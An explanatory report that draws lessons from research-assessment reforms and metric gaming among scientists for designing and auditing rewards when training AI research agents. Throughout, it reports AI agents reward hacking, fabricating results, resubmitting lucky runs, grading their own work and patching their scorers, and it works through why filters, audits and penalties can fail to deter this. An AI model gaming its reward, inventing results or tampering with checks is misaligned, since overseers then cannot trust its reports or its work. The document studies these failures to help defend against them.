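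Funders can also remove journals from their approved lists. Norway has done this with several open-access journals of questionable quality, according to the Research on Research Institute's *Norway*. Removal stops future payments to researchers who publish in those journals, but it doesn't recover past payments. Ukraine had the same problem.

Individual researchers can be excluded too. Clarivate, which owns Web of Science, publishes an annual list of highly cited researchers, and one of the main university rankings gives credit for each person on it. Clarivate now screens candidates for extreme self-citation, unusual citation among small groups and implausibly high output. It excluded more than 500 candidates in 2022 and more than 2,000 in 2024. The increase could reflect more gaming or stricter screening. In 2023 Clarivate also left out the whole field of mathematics, where papers receive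 so few citations that a small group could distort the results.

Excluding a suspect item from the count works when the evaluator can recognise it before rewarding it and researchers are slow to find a substitute. An AI developer can reverse a mistaken reward more easily than a science funder can, because restoring an earlier version of the model undoes the reward's effect, while a ministry cannot take back a promotion and everything that followed from it.

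Agents have an advantage in finding substitutes. If a cheating run scores 1, an honest run scores 0.3, and a filter gives zero to the 60% of cheating runs it detects, cheating still scores 0.4 on average, so training favours it. The filter would have to catch more than 70% of cheating runs before honest work scored higher, and training would still favour whatever kinds of cheating it missed. Exclusions therefore suit exploits that a program can identify with near certainty, such as a network that has access to the words it is supposed to predict. For anything less clear, repairing the test so that the exploit no longer raises the score is safer.

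### Adjusting for field and authors

Field normalisation compares a paper with others like it. The usual formula is

normalised citations = citations received ÷ average citations of papers from the same field and year

Suppose a mathematics paper has 6 citations in a field where the average is 3, and a biology paper has 30 in a field where the average is 20. Dividing each paper's citations by its field's average gives the mathematics paper a score of 2 and the biology paper 1.5, even though the biology paper has five times as many citations. Without this adjustment, a funder would mostly be rewarding universities for doing biology.

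Author normalisation divides the credit for a paper among its authors, as Norway's formula did, so adding a colleague who did no work reduces the real authors' shares. Koltun and Hafner's results for the h-index are some of the best evidence for any safeguard of this kind, but they show how well the adjusted measure ranked people, not how people would have behaved if funders had rewarded it.

Both adjustments depend on researchers not being able to easily change the facts they use. Falsifying an author list to gain credit under divided counting is fairly hard, since leaving out a real contributor may start a dispute. The field is easier to change, as when some British universities moved their economists to the business panel and so, in effect, chose whom they would be compared with.

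In AI training, the nearest equivalent of a field is a task. Tong and colleagues matched each pair of papers by field, but their judge's accuracy still varied between fields. The most accurate version was right on 89.7% of pairs in mathematics and 77.4% in fields outside computer science, mathematics and physics. An agent trained on its judgements would receive noisier rewards in some subjects than in others.

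Many training methods also make the adjustment automatically, because they compare each attempt with other attempts at the same task. An agent gains nothing from an easy task if all its attempts at that task score equally well. This should work better on agents than field normalisation does on scientists, provided the developer assigns the tasks. If the agent picks its own datasets or questions, as The AI Scientist v2 did, it can also choose its comparison group.

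Dividing credit among authors has no direct use for AI researchers, because copies of one model working together don't each need credit, and training them usually changes the same set of weights. Dividing credit by computing time may serve the purpose better, since it would keep a developer from mistaking a larger search for a better researcher. But it could also discourage worthwhile experiments that need a lot of computing time, so it seems more useful for comparing agents than for training them.

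### Several indicators instead of one

A researcher who can game one indicator may not be able to game four. Norway's system for hospitals and research institutes uses four indicators: publication points, grants from the European Commission, grants from the Research Council of Norway, and other public and private income. If each had equal weight, dishonestly doubling one would raise the total by a quarter.

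The protection is smaller when the indicators overlap. Three of Norway's four indicators are forms of income, so an institute that is good at raising money will do well on most of them. In Italy, one self-citation could raise both a candidate's citation count and h-index. By the formula for linked judgements, five indicators whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are as informative as 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent ones.

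Judging scientists by several indicators at once discourages gaming because each indicator takes time to satisfy, and beyond some point it is easier to do good research than to fake every sign of it. An AI agent can produce many of these signs with very little effort, because documentation, a thorough list of references, a discussion of limitations and a convincing account of the method are all text. It takes more effort to satisfy an indicator that depends on something outside the agent's text, such as whether a method still works on new data.

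No study has directly measured how the difficulty of gaming an agent's reward changes as developers add indicators. The closest example is Faraday's reward, which has five criteria. One judge grades all five after reading the same record, so a persuasive record could raise every score together. Using different kinds of evidence for different criteria would help more than adding a sixth criterion to the same rubric.

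An agent's reward also depends on how the developer combines the indicators. Faraday's plain average could let a dishonest agent beat an honest one, but multiplying the average of the other four criteria by the integrity score would prevent this. In the earlier example, the dishonest agent would then score 0.9 × 0 = 0, and the honest one 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. However, any mistake in judging integrity would then affect the entire reward.

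Equal weights may also hide very unequal influence. Suppose a reward is the average of a test score and a rubric grade. Among attempts at the same task, the test scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 and the grades have one of 0.02. The test score then has ten times as much influence on which attempts earn the highest reward. If every attempt scores the same on an indicator, that indicator has no influence. A developer should therefore check both the weight of each indicator and how much it varies during training.

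### Lower stakes

Scientists have less reason to game a measure when little depends on it, as the normal citation patterns in Belgium, Croatia and Sweden suggest. But the stakes can be high even when little money is involved, as in Norway, where managers turned the country's indicator into individual targets.

For people, gaming takes effort and carries some risk, so a small reward may not be worth pursuing. A developer might hope to get the same result by making an agent's reward smaller. In a common form of reinforcement learning, this has no effect. Tong and colleagues used this form, in which the model makes a group of attempts at the same task and the training algorithm converts each reward r into an "advantage":

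advantage = (r − mean) ÷ standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. The algorithm makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If the developer multiplies every reward by ten, the mean and the standard deviation both become ten times larger as well:

(10r − 10 × mean) ÷ (10 × standard deviation) = (r − mean) ÷ standard deviation

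The tens cancel. Four invented attempts show the same thing in numbers:

| | Attempt A | Attempt B | Attempt C | Attempt D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Advantage | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| Reward multiplied by ten | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Advantage | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |

Dividing every reward by ten makes no difference either. Worse, the method can turn a trivial gain into a strong incentive. If nine of ten attempts score 0 and one scores 1, the successful attempt has an advantage of 3. If it scores 0.01 instead, its advantage is still 3. An exploit that gains a hundredth of a point when everything else ties is reinforced as strongly as a breakthrough. (In practice, programs often add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, which matters only when the rewards are almost identical.)

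Similarly, a department's position in university rankings depends on how it compares with others, not on how much money each grade brings. This may be one reason small sums produced strong reactions. Some training methods subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation, so the size of the reward can matter unless another part of the training rescales it.

A developer who wants to lower the stakes has to change something that the division doesn't cancel. The simplest option is to train for fewer steps, which gives the model less opportunity to adapt to the reward. Stopping Si and colleagues' training run earlier would have preserved more variety in the model's ideas, but the average would have improved less.

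Another option is a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model. Tong and colleagues' training objective has roughly this form:

objective = gain from high-advantage attempts − β × drift

Drift is how far the model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is not divided by the standard deviation, so changing β does change the balance.

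If the advantages stay fixed and training continues until the gain and the penalty balance, the odds of a behaviour relative to its alternative are multiplied by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference between their advantages. For example, an exploit that appears in 1% of the starting model's attempts and has an advantage 1 higher than that of honest work ends up in about 36% of attempts with β at 0.25, and in under 3% with β at 1. In real training the advantages shift as behaviour changes, and most runs stop before reaching this balance, so the figures show only the direction and rough scale of the effect.

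The penalty also holds back good behaviour. It restrains a brilliant idea that the starting model would propose in 1% of attempts as much as it restrains the exploit. A developer who expects the agent to discover something new can't make the penalty very strong without giving up much of what the training was for.

The remaining option is to give the measure less weight relative to other rewards, since multiplying the whole reward by a constant has no effect. The developer has to allow for how much each part varies. In the example of the test score and the rubric grade, cutting the test score's weight from 50% to 10% would only make the two about equally influential, because weight times variation is 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.020 for the test score and 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 for the rubric grade. Reducing the measure's relative weight is the closest match to what Holmström and Milgrom recommended for employers,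 and it depends on having another reward that captures what the test misses.

When a developer uses a score only to select ideas, and not for training, the size of the reward doesn't matter, because multiplying every score by ten leaves the same idea on top. The developer could lower the stakes by comparing fewer candidates, or by choosing at random among those that pass a reasonable threshold.

### Withdrawing a measure

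When Australia replaced its publication formula with panels in 2010, it also ranked more than 20,000 journals. The top 5% in each field received an A*, the next 15% an A, the next 30% a B and the remaining 50% a C. The ranks were supposed to help panels judge a department's work as a whole, but research managers at some universities began setting targets for publishing in A* and A journals. In May 2011 the research minister, Kim Carr, dropped the ranks, citing this misuse. In the next assessment, panels saw which journals a department had used most and judged those journals themselves.

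Unlike the publication count, which the government had failed to remove in 1999, the ranks were withdrawn unusually quickly, after official use in only one assessment. But journal ranks remained in use in Australia. Business schools, for example, continued to use a separate list maintained by their deans' council. Without a comparison group, it is hard to know how much the withdrawal changed where academics published.

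Norway has separated measurement from funding more explicitly. Since it stopped using its funding formula for universities, the government has kept the four indicators for statistical purposes only, according to the Research on Research Institute. An indicator that no longer affects funding may become more informative again, but only if managers and hiring committees also stop rewarding people for it.

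Withdrawing a measure is politically difficult because people and institutions have adapted to it and will defend it. Withdrawal also works only if they can change their habits afterwards. A developer has an advantage on both points, since no agent can lobby a committee to keep its reward and the developer can switch the reward off in minutes.

Removing a reward stops further pressure towards an exploit, but the habits the model has already learned remain in its weights. Training on a better reward may remove them slowly or only in the situations it covers. Going back to a version saved before the problem began is usually cleaner, but the developer must have saved versions regularly and know roughly when the problem started. The old score can help identify that time if the developer keeps recording it without rewarding it. A gap between the old and new scores shows where one of them has stopped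 tracking good research, but the developer still has to examine the work to find out which.

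## Safeguards that check the work behind the number

Metrics let institutions judge research without examining it closely. Reformers have tried to bring close examination back by asking evaluators to read the work, encouraging other scientists to recompute or repeat it, and asking researchers to commit to a plan before they see the results. Many universities have promised to rely less on metrics, but most still use them. The clearest change came from journals that decide whether to publish a study before its results exist. Rerunning experiments and registering plans should work better on AI agents than on scientists, because a developer can make both automatic. Expert reading is harder to apply to agents, because they produce far more than people can read.

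### Reading the work instead of the metrics

The *San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment* (DORA) is the best-known call for evaluators to read the work itself. A group of journal editors and publishers began drafting it at a cell biology conference in December 2012. The first of its 18 recommendations is not to use the journal impact factor, or any other journal-based metric, to judge individual articles or scientists. A few papers attract most of a journal's citations, so the journal's average is a poor guide to any one paper, and editors can manipulate it. DORA also recommends that institutions state their criteria openly, give a paper's content much more weight than the journal's name, and credit datasets and software. It doesn't reject all metrics, and recommends ones that describe individual articles.

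According to *Volume isn't openness* (2026), the Leiden Manifesto and The Metric Tide, both from 2015, recommend combining expert judgement with indicators interpreted in context, and recognising contributions such as data, software and public engagement.

The Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA) asks its members to change their own procedures. Its 2022 agreement has four core commitments:

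1. Recognise the diversity of contributions to research.
2. Base assessment mainly on qualitative judgement, with peer review at its centre and indicators in support.
3. Abandon inappropriate uses of metrics such as the impact factor and the h-index.
4. Avoid using rankings of research organisations to assess research.

Each institution chooses its own indicators, as *A framework for assessing the trustworthiness of scientific research findings* (2026) explains.

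More than 23,000 people and almost 2,900 organisations had signed DORA by June 2023, according to *The SCOPE framework* (2024), and CoARA's agreement has 923 signatories. There is much less evidence that practice has changed. *Use of the Journal Impact Factor in academic review, promotion, and tenure* (McKiernan, Schimanski and colleagues, 2019) examined documents from a representative sample of American and Canadian universities and found that 40% of the research-intensive universities mentioned the impact factor or something close to it. Of all the institutions that mentioned it, 87% supported its use in at least one document, and none prohibited it. *Evolving DORA*, from ASCB, the cell biology society that hosted the original meeting, cites the 40% figure as a sign that awareness doesn't always lead to action.

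*Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion* (Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues, 2025) analysed 532 policies for promotion to full professor from 121 countries. Weighted by the number of researchers in each country, 92% of the policies used quantitative measures of research output and 77% used qualitative ones, so at least 69% used both. Policies covering 11% of candidates included a warning against misusing publication metrics. In richer countries, 89% of universities' own policies included a qualitative measure, compared with 34% of national policies. The study took a single snapshot, so it can't show a trend, and committees may not follow the written policies.

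Italy's National Research Council (CNR) shows how a reform can weaken when committees apply it. CNR joined CoARA in November 2022, and eight months later it opened promotion competitions that cited the four commitments. It then let 90 committees write their own criteria. For *Mind the Gap*, Di Donato, Mannocci and colleagues (2026) read all 4,090 criteria and classed a criterion as qualitative only if the committee had to look at the content of the work. A rule that gave 0.1 points for every ten hours of teaching would not qualify. Among the committees choosing senior researchers, 54% applied mainly mechanical criteria to at least half of the items. Committees also seem to have treated the order of a list in CNR's instructions as a ranking of how much each kind of work was worth.

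The competitions came soon after CNR signed, so later rounds may look better. In a 2024 survey that Di Donato and colleagues cite, reform was planned or under way at 70.9% of institutions and fully implemented at 10.9%, which suggests that most were at a similar stage.

Ghent and Utrecht universities stopped using the impact factor to evaluate individuals, according to *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* (2026), and the Swiss National Science Foundation asks biologists and medical researchers to list only their four most important contributions. Utrecht's medical centre requires a descriptive portfolio for hiring and promotion, according to a case study from DORA. To explain why this matters, a Canadian university leader quoted in University Affairs' *The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment continues to gain traction* cites a professor there who developed a test of how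 well elderly patients function and published it in a journal with an impact factor of two. About 20 million people a year now use the test. None of this evidence shows whether the reformed institutions choose better scientists.

Expert reading requires people with the time and knowledge to judge the content, and a developer can't supply enough of them to score every attempt in training. The training run that Si and colleagues described produced 10,240 ideas. At an hour per idea, one person working 1,600 hours a year would need more than six years to read them. Experts could instead read the final candidates and a random sample of the rest, to check whether the automatic score still reflects the quality of the research.

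A developer avoids CNR's main difficulty because training applies the reward directly, but an LLM judge can still apply a sensible instruction mechanically. For example, if a rubric includes scientific integrity, the judge might just check for a paragraph about limitations.

### Audit and replication

Reproducing a result means rerunning the original analysis on the original data, while replicating it means repeating the study with new data. Journals mostly leave both to volunteers, who often skip even quick checks. *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (Hullman, 2026) cites an analysis of 201 articles in PLOS journals, in which only 14% had a review that mentioned opening the authors' preregistered plan. Checking is also hard when authors leave out data or code, and Obels et al. (2020) note that most scientists have never learned how to make their work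 reproducible.

A developer can require the agent to submit its code, then rerun it on a separate computer that the agent can't reach, with new random settings and data the agent hasn't seen. The reward should depend on the recomputed number, so that an invented result earns no reward. Rerunning the code this way would have caught some basic failures in an early version of The AI Scientist. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an independent evaluation in which coding errors stopped five of the system's twelve experiments. Four of the seven papers it then wrote contained wrong or invented numbers.

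Developers might hope to save money by auditing rarely and punishing severely, as tax authorities do. This can fail with the training method that divides rewards by their standard deviation, because the division limits how much a penalty can hurt. Suppose that a group of ten attempts contains five honest ones, which score 0.3, and five that cheat and score 1:

| | Total advantage of the five cheating attempts | Total advantage of the five honest attempts |
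|---|---|---|
| No cheat caught | +5 | −5 |
| One cheat caught, with an enormous penalty | −1.67 | +1.67 |

A larger penalty also increases the standard deviation, so the caught attempt's advantage can't fall below −3. Each of the other nine attempts, including the four undetected cheats, gets about +0.33. If audits catch at most one cheat per group, they must catch one in more than three-quarters of the groups to keep training from favouring cheating, however large the penalty. Recomputing every result before giving any reward is safer. For experiments that run on computers, this roughly doubles the computation at worst.

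Recomputing a result confirms that the code produces it, but doesn't show whether the agent chose the analysis fairly. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same American health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no relationship. Both had to use defensible methods, and both succeeded. The first agent estimated that depression scores, on a scale from 0 to 27, were 0.045 points lower for each extra 10 units of vitamin D, a highly significant result (p = 0.0006). The second found essentially no effect (p = 0.855).

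The two results conflict less than they appear to. After conversion to the same units, the second agent's margin of error runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent had mainly chosen a less precise analysis and reported the result as an absence of evidence. An auditor who reran either analysis would reproduce its result.

The agent's full log can reveal this kind of choice. In Luo and colleagues' tests, auditors classified papers correctly 53.7% of the time from the paper alone and 81.5% of the time when they also had the records of the work. The software around the agent should write the log, since an agent that keeps its own log could leave things out.

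Fa and Culjak also want authors to submit an analysis that others can run, so that a reviewer can have another agent try to refute the main claim. Scientists have always known that they should look for ways their results could be wrong, but each extra check took time they could have spent on the next paper. Now that agents can produce an analysis with very little effort, they can try to refute it just as easily. However, Hullman cites a calculation that a typical economics paper would need about 7,000 checks, up from about 50, to keep false findings at the same rate.

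Replication with new data is a stronger test, but Hullman warns against treating a high replication rate as proof. A false result can replicate reliably if every attempt has the same flaw, such as test answers that leaked into the training data. A real improvement can also fail to replicate because the test is too small or the original claim was too broad. A developer learns most from a replication that changes the part of the original experiment that seems most likely to be wrong.

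A simple method from You and colleagues for choosing among checks is to divide the effort each one takes by how decisive its evidence is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and prefer the lowest result. A ten-hour check that settles the question scores 10. A two-hour check with a decisiveness of 0.1 scores 20, so the ten-hour check is the better choice.

Audits work when the auditor is independent, has access to the evidence, and can change what happens to whoever is audited. All three conditions are easier to meet with an AI agent doing computational research than with a scientist, but agents offer no such advantage in a field like biology, where repeating an experiment may take months.

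### Committing before the results are known

Preregistration means recording a hypothesis and an analysis plan before seeing the data. It is supposed to prevent researchers from trying many analyses and reporting only the one that worked, or from inventing a hypothesis to fit the result. In a Registered Report, the journal also reviews the introduction and methods before the researchers collect any data. If it accepts the plan, it promises to publish the study whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan.

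Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared standard psychology articles with Registered Reports in *An Excess of Positive Results*. The first hypothesis in each article was supported in 96% of the 152 standard articles but in only 44% of the 71 Registered Reports.

A 96% success rate is hard to believe. Studies with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, would succeed only 80% of the time even if every hypothesis were true. If half of the hypotheses were true, the same power and a 5% false-positive rate would give a success rate close to 44%. Scheel and colleagues think that less selective publication, fewer false positives or both plausibly explain the gap. Scientists may also prefer Registered Reports for claims they already doubt, which could explain part of it.

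Preregistration alone seems to do much less. van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered, and left out Registered Reports:

| | Preregistered | Not preregistered |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of results that were positive | 69% | 68% |
| Studies that calculated the sample size they needed | 55% | 23% |
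| Median sample size | 216 | 116 |

The preregistered studies were larger and better planned, but they did not report fewer positive results. The 68% figure is lower than the 96% for standard articles partly because van den Akker and colleagues counted many results in each article, including minor ones. They also describe two earlier studies that grouped preregistered articles with Registered Reports and found gaps of 15 and 18 percentage points.

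The difference may arise partly because journals can still reject a preregistered study with a disappointing result, and researchers can decide not to submit it. Reviewers who don't open the plan also won't notice if the study departs from it. But researchers choose whether to preregister, so none of these comparisons can establish cause.

Registered Reports also appear to be good research. In a study described in *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, 353 researchers rated 29 Registered Reports and 57 comparable articles on 19 criteria. The Registered Reports scored much higher on rigour and about the same on novelty. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, found that in the 1970s, before the practice had that name, a parapsychology journal began reviewing studies before their data were collected. Seventeen years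 of its articles provide circumstantial evidence that this reduced questionable research methods.

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes requiring AI agents to register every hypothesis in a shared repository before running a simulation or an automated laboratory test. Preregistration gives human researchers extra work, but for an agent it can be one automatic request in the software that runs its experiments. Avoiding it would require deliberately bypassing that software. The repository would also preserve failed hypotheses, which journals rarely publish, and later models could learn from them.

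A developer can enforce preregistration more strictly than a journal can. The system can withhold the data until the agent has filed a plan, then compare each final report with its plan, a check that human reviewers usually omit.

An agent can also file plans with very little effort. If it registers 100 tests of effects that don't exist, about five will be significant at the usual 5% threshold, and each will have a valid preregistration. Because the register lists all 100 tests, a developer could require a p-value below 0.05 ÷ 100, or 0.0005, before believing any of the results.

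Hullman objects to making preregistration a general requirement. Researchers can draw valid conclusions after looking at the data if they account for how they chose the analysis, and a strict rule would penalise exploration. Machine learning often advances through trial and error. A sensible compromise is to let the agent explore freely, then make it register one claim and test that claim once on data it hasn't seen.

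A developer could also copy Registered Reports by grading the plan in advance and rewarding the agent for carrying it out faithfully, whatever the result. Like the advance grants in Asaria and colleagues' society, this would give the agent little reason to manufacture a positive finding, but also little reason to make a discovery. This kind of reward is therefore better suited to an agent that tests existing claims than to one that searches for new methods.

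### Automated reviewers

Hullman distinguishes two uses of AI in peer review. Integrity filtering checks whether a paper is what it claims to be by testing whether the cited sources exist, the text is original, and the code produces the reported numbers. A paper that fails has a definite problem, though passing doesn't make it good. Epistemic filtering judges how much a paper is worth to science from signals that a machine can detect, which might include whether the study was preregistered or how often the result survives changes to the analysis. Hullman examined 23 recent papers on automated evaluation and found that this literature blurs the two uses.

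She argues that any signal used to rank papers will become a target, drawing effort away from work it doesn't capture, such as building better theories. Developers can't solve this by finding a signal that nobody can game, because no fixed set of detectable features separates good science from bad. For example, a filter that favoured results that hold up under most analyses might have discouraged early work on large language models, whose gains varied a lot between tests. The problem remains even if a human makes the final decision, because reviewers often rely too heavily on whatever the software highlights.

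This argument shows that a ranking signal will attract effort, but not how quickly it will stop being useful. Overloaded human reviewers also rank papers badly, so a flawed signal could still be an improvement. Hullman accepts this and doesn't call for a ban. She wants developers to state what each signal is supposed to reveal, which decision it should inform, when it will mislead and how authors are likely to respond. In her own test, using a model fitted to psychology studies, knowing whether a result had replicated helped in judging how strong the evidence was, but not in judging whether the effect ran in the reported direction.

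There is a good case for automating integrity checks, because software can run the code for every submission and human reviewers don't have time to. You et al. point to recent work that automatically compares papers with their code. But the software has to examine evidence, not just the author's description of it. You et al. also cite an experiment at the NeurIPS 2024 conference in which an AI assistant helped authors complete a checklist. Compliance improved, but authors could satisfy the assistant with fabricated justifications.

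AI reviewers that mostly read text can miss fabricated research. Liu and colleagues describe a study in which agents wrote papers about experiments that never took place, and AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of them. Some reviewers raised integrity concerns but still gave the paper a passing score. A failed integrity check should therefore block the reward, whatever score the paper receives.

AI reviewers also have trouble judging worth. In a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals, human reviewers were more likely to select proposals that people had rated as novel, but the language model GPT-4o was not. Using several models may not help much. When Bisht and colleagues asked models to suggest new hypotheses for papers on materials science, ten answers from one model contained the equivalent of 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten answers from ten different models contained only 3.6. If models are as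 similar in judging papers as they are in generating ideas, a panel of them adds little independent opinion.

Feedback from any checker can also teach an agent to satisfy the checker instead of improving its research.

### How superficial review can lock in

Liu and colleagues built a mathematical model of how authors and reviewers influence one another. Authors write either exploratory papers or "acceptance-oriented" ones designed to please reviewers. Reviewers either assess papers carefully or rely on superficial signs of quality. Both groups gradually adopt whichever approach brings them greater rewards.

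In the main example, acceptance is worth 1 to an author. An acceptance-oriented paper costs 0.1 to produce and an exploratory one costs 0.2. The author's average payoff is the chance of acceptance minus the cost:

| | Careful review | Superficial review |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance-oriented paper | 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35 | 0.65 − 0.10 = 0.55 |
| Exploratory paper | 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45 | 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25 |

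The advantage of writing an acceptance-oriented paper is

D = α + β(1 − a)y

Here y is the share of reviewers who are superficial, and a is the share of papers that an outside auditor carefully assesses and decides on. The constant α is the advantage when every review is careful, 0.35 − 0.45 = −0.1. The constant β is the increase in that advantage when every review is superficial instead, from −0.1 to +0.3, so β is 0.4.

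Without audits, D becomes positive once more than a quarter of reviews are superficial, so authors can start switching to acceptance-oriented papers while most reviewing is still careful. As they write more of these papers, the workload grows and careful review becomes less attractive. In the example, reviewers prefer to be superficial once more than half of authors write such papers. After that, each group's behavior discourages the other from changing back. An author who returns to exploratory work gets more rejections, and a reviewer who returns to careful assessment takes on more work for too little benefit.

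The change wouldn't affect the number of accepted papers, because the acceptance rate is 65% either way. But if an acceptance-oriented paper has 60% of the scientific value of an exploratory one, the value per submission falls from 0.65 to 0.39.

Audits can reverse the cycle if they make exploratory work the more rewarding choice even when every ordinary reviewer is superficial. In the model, this requires auditors to assess more than three-quarters of papers. Fewer audits may protect a community where most reviewing is still careful, but they can leave an established cycle in place. Paying reviewers to be careful can also work, and the payments can end once enough people have changed their habits.

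The cycle is harder to break when papers cost less to produce. If the cost of an acceptance-oriented paper falls from 0.10 to 0.05, α rises to −0.05 and the audit threshold rises to 87.5%. If the cost falls to zero, even auditing every paper would only make authors indifferent between the two kinds of work.

Liu and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from a real conference. The result also depends on their assumption that acceptance-oriented papers are worth less than exploratory ones. If they were worth more, the same shift would benefit science. The model assumes that the institution pays for auditors on top of its existing reviewers. If it took them from the same pool, ordinary reviewing could get worse.

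An LLM judge costs money to run, so a developer whose agents start producing ten times as many results may spend less on judging each one, and the same cycle could begin. If software can recompute the results, the developer can avoid this by checking every one. Recomputing a result doesn't show whether it is new or important, so those judgements will still depend on how much careful reading the developer is willing to pay for.

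## Setting and watching a reward for an AI researcher: a worked example

In this example, a laboratory wants to train an AI agent to choose and run machine-learning experiments. The laboratory and its figures are invented, but research from 2026 bears on most of its decisions. In each run, the agent gets a program that trains a small image-recognition model. It has a day to improve the program and then submits the best model it has trained. The laboratory measures that model's accuracy on a benchmark, a standard set of test images. If the accuracy is at least one percentage point higher than the original program's, the run passes and earns a reward of 1. Otherwise it earns 0.

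The laboratory can make honest work earn more reward than gaming, but only if it rarely flags honest runs as gamed and keeps checking how many gamed runs it catches.

### What the reward stands for

Before training starts, the laboratory writes down that it wants methods that would help other people train other models. It also writes down what the benchmark score leaves out: whether a method works on other images or larger models, how much computing it needs, and what the failed experiments showed. The dispute over Australia's publication formula is a good reason to do this early. That dispute dragged on partly because the two sides measured quality in different ways.

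Some of these omissions can become part of the score. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) describes the closest published protocol to this example. Teams of five agents received a small language model with a fault, such as flattering its users, and had up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced the fault. Their score was a geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero if even one benchmark did not improve. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to new tests. The invented laboratory therefore switches to three sets of images. A run now passes if average accuracy rises by a point and accuracy doesn't fall on any set.

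A check on side effects can still be too weak to catch them. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly harmed the model's general abilities, but with their sample sizes, a loss had to exceed about 11 to 13 points to count as significant. The best method for each of the ten faults lowered the model's score on an instruction-following test, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, yet all ten passed the check.

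### The cheapest way to earn it

Australian universities soon worked out how much money each publication earned them. Before its agent does the same, the laboratory should work out how much reward each of the agent's outputs would earn.

One easy way to pass without a real improvement is to train many models and submit the best. Suppose that training the same program repeatedly gives accuracies with a standard deviation of half a point. A change that does nothing will then appear to gain the full point needed to pass about 2.3% of the time. If the agent trains 50 models and submits the best, it has a 68% chance of passing. Chen and colleagues scanned the records of 1,601 methods for cheating and flagged 39, including 26 in which an agent had rerun the same method in the hope of a higher score. The laboratory can prevent this by having the agent submit the program instead of the model, then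 training one new model from it. The chance that a useless change passes then falls back to 2.3%.

Other shortcuts are harder to guess, so the laboratory can search for them. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes BenchJack, an agent that looks for flaws in a benchmark and then builds an exploit that gets the highest score without solving any of the problems. The laboratory could run a similar agent against its own scorer, fix the flaws it finds and run the agent again.

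A simpler check uses the model before any training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied programming tasks with about three tests each. Zhang sampled 16 answers per task from an untrained model and counted those that passed these tests but failed a larger set of about 105. The tasks with the most such answers were largely the ones on which training later rewarded wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The check finds only mistakes the model already makes, so it would miss a trick the agent discovers during training.

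### Keeping the scorer out of reach

The agent shouldn't grade its own research, just as British universities don't grade theirs. One task that Huang and colleagues set required agents to certify a model, and every agent that attempted it built its own evaluation and graded itself. Asking agents to critique their own work doesn't help much. Prasad and colleagues had agents judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it, and the agents still reward hacked in 56.3% of those runs, compared with 55.6% of runs without the instruction.

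In Chen and colleagues' protocol, a separate program scored every trained model. The agents never saw a test question, and the operating system blocked their access to the held-out data. Before training, each agent also had to describe its method in a short paper, which the system froze so the agent could not rewrite its reasons after seeing the result. One automated monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another checked that it matched the paper. If the agent edited the code afterwards, it had to get approval again.

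The hypothetical laboratory copies most of this. It also keeps a fourth set of images and never shows the agent its scores on them, because an agent that receives thousands of scores from the same test can gradually learn what scores well on that particular test.

The separation is easy to get slightly wrong. In Srikanth and colleagues' system, a fault in one of the private scoring scripts made it fail on every case if any single case failed. The final agent's code included a patch that prevented this. The patch seems to have been harmless, but an agent that can fix its scorer may also be able to damage it. The laboratory should let the agent report faults and have a person fix them.

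### How often to audit and how much to punish

Retraining every program removes lucky and invented results, but someone has to read the log to find out that the agent downloaded near-copies of the test images and trained on them. The laboratory can't read every log carefully, so it audits a random quarter of the runs. If an audit detects gaming in 80% of the gamed runs it covers, the laboratory catches 20% of all gamed runs. A caught run loses its reward and receives a penalty L.

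Suppose honest work passes 30% of the time and gaming always passes unless an audit catches it. Honest work then earns 0.3 on average. Gaming earns 1 in the 80% of cases that escape and loses L in the other 20%, so the laboratory needs

0.8 − 0.2L < 0.3

which means that L must exceed 2.5. If it catches only 10% of gamed runs, the condition becomes 0.9 − 0.1L < 0.3, and L must exceed 6. These figures assume a training method that doesn't divide rewards by their standard deviation, since that division limits how much any penalty can hurt.

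Audits also flag some honest runs by mistake. If this happens to a share f of honest runs, honest work earns 0.3 × (1 − f) − fL on average, so raising the penalty L also lowers the reward for honest work. L therefore has an upper limit too, because an agent that hands back the original program unchanged earns 0 and risks nothing. If honest work earns less than 0 on average, the agent does best by not trying.

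| Gamed runs caught | Honest runs wrongly accused | L must exceed | L must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 2.5 | no limit |
| 20% | 2% | 2.8 | 14.7 |
| 20% | 5% | 3.4 | 5.7 |
| 20% | 10% | 5.3 | 2.7 (impossible) |
| 10% | 0% | 6.0 | no limit |
| 10% | 2% | 7.6 | 14.7 |
| 10% | 5% | 12.3 | 5.7 (impossible) |

In the two impossible cases, any penalty large enough to deter gaming also makes honest work an expected loss. The laboratory would have to improve its audits before it could set a workable penalty.

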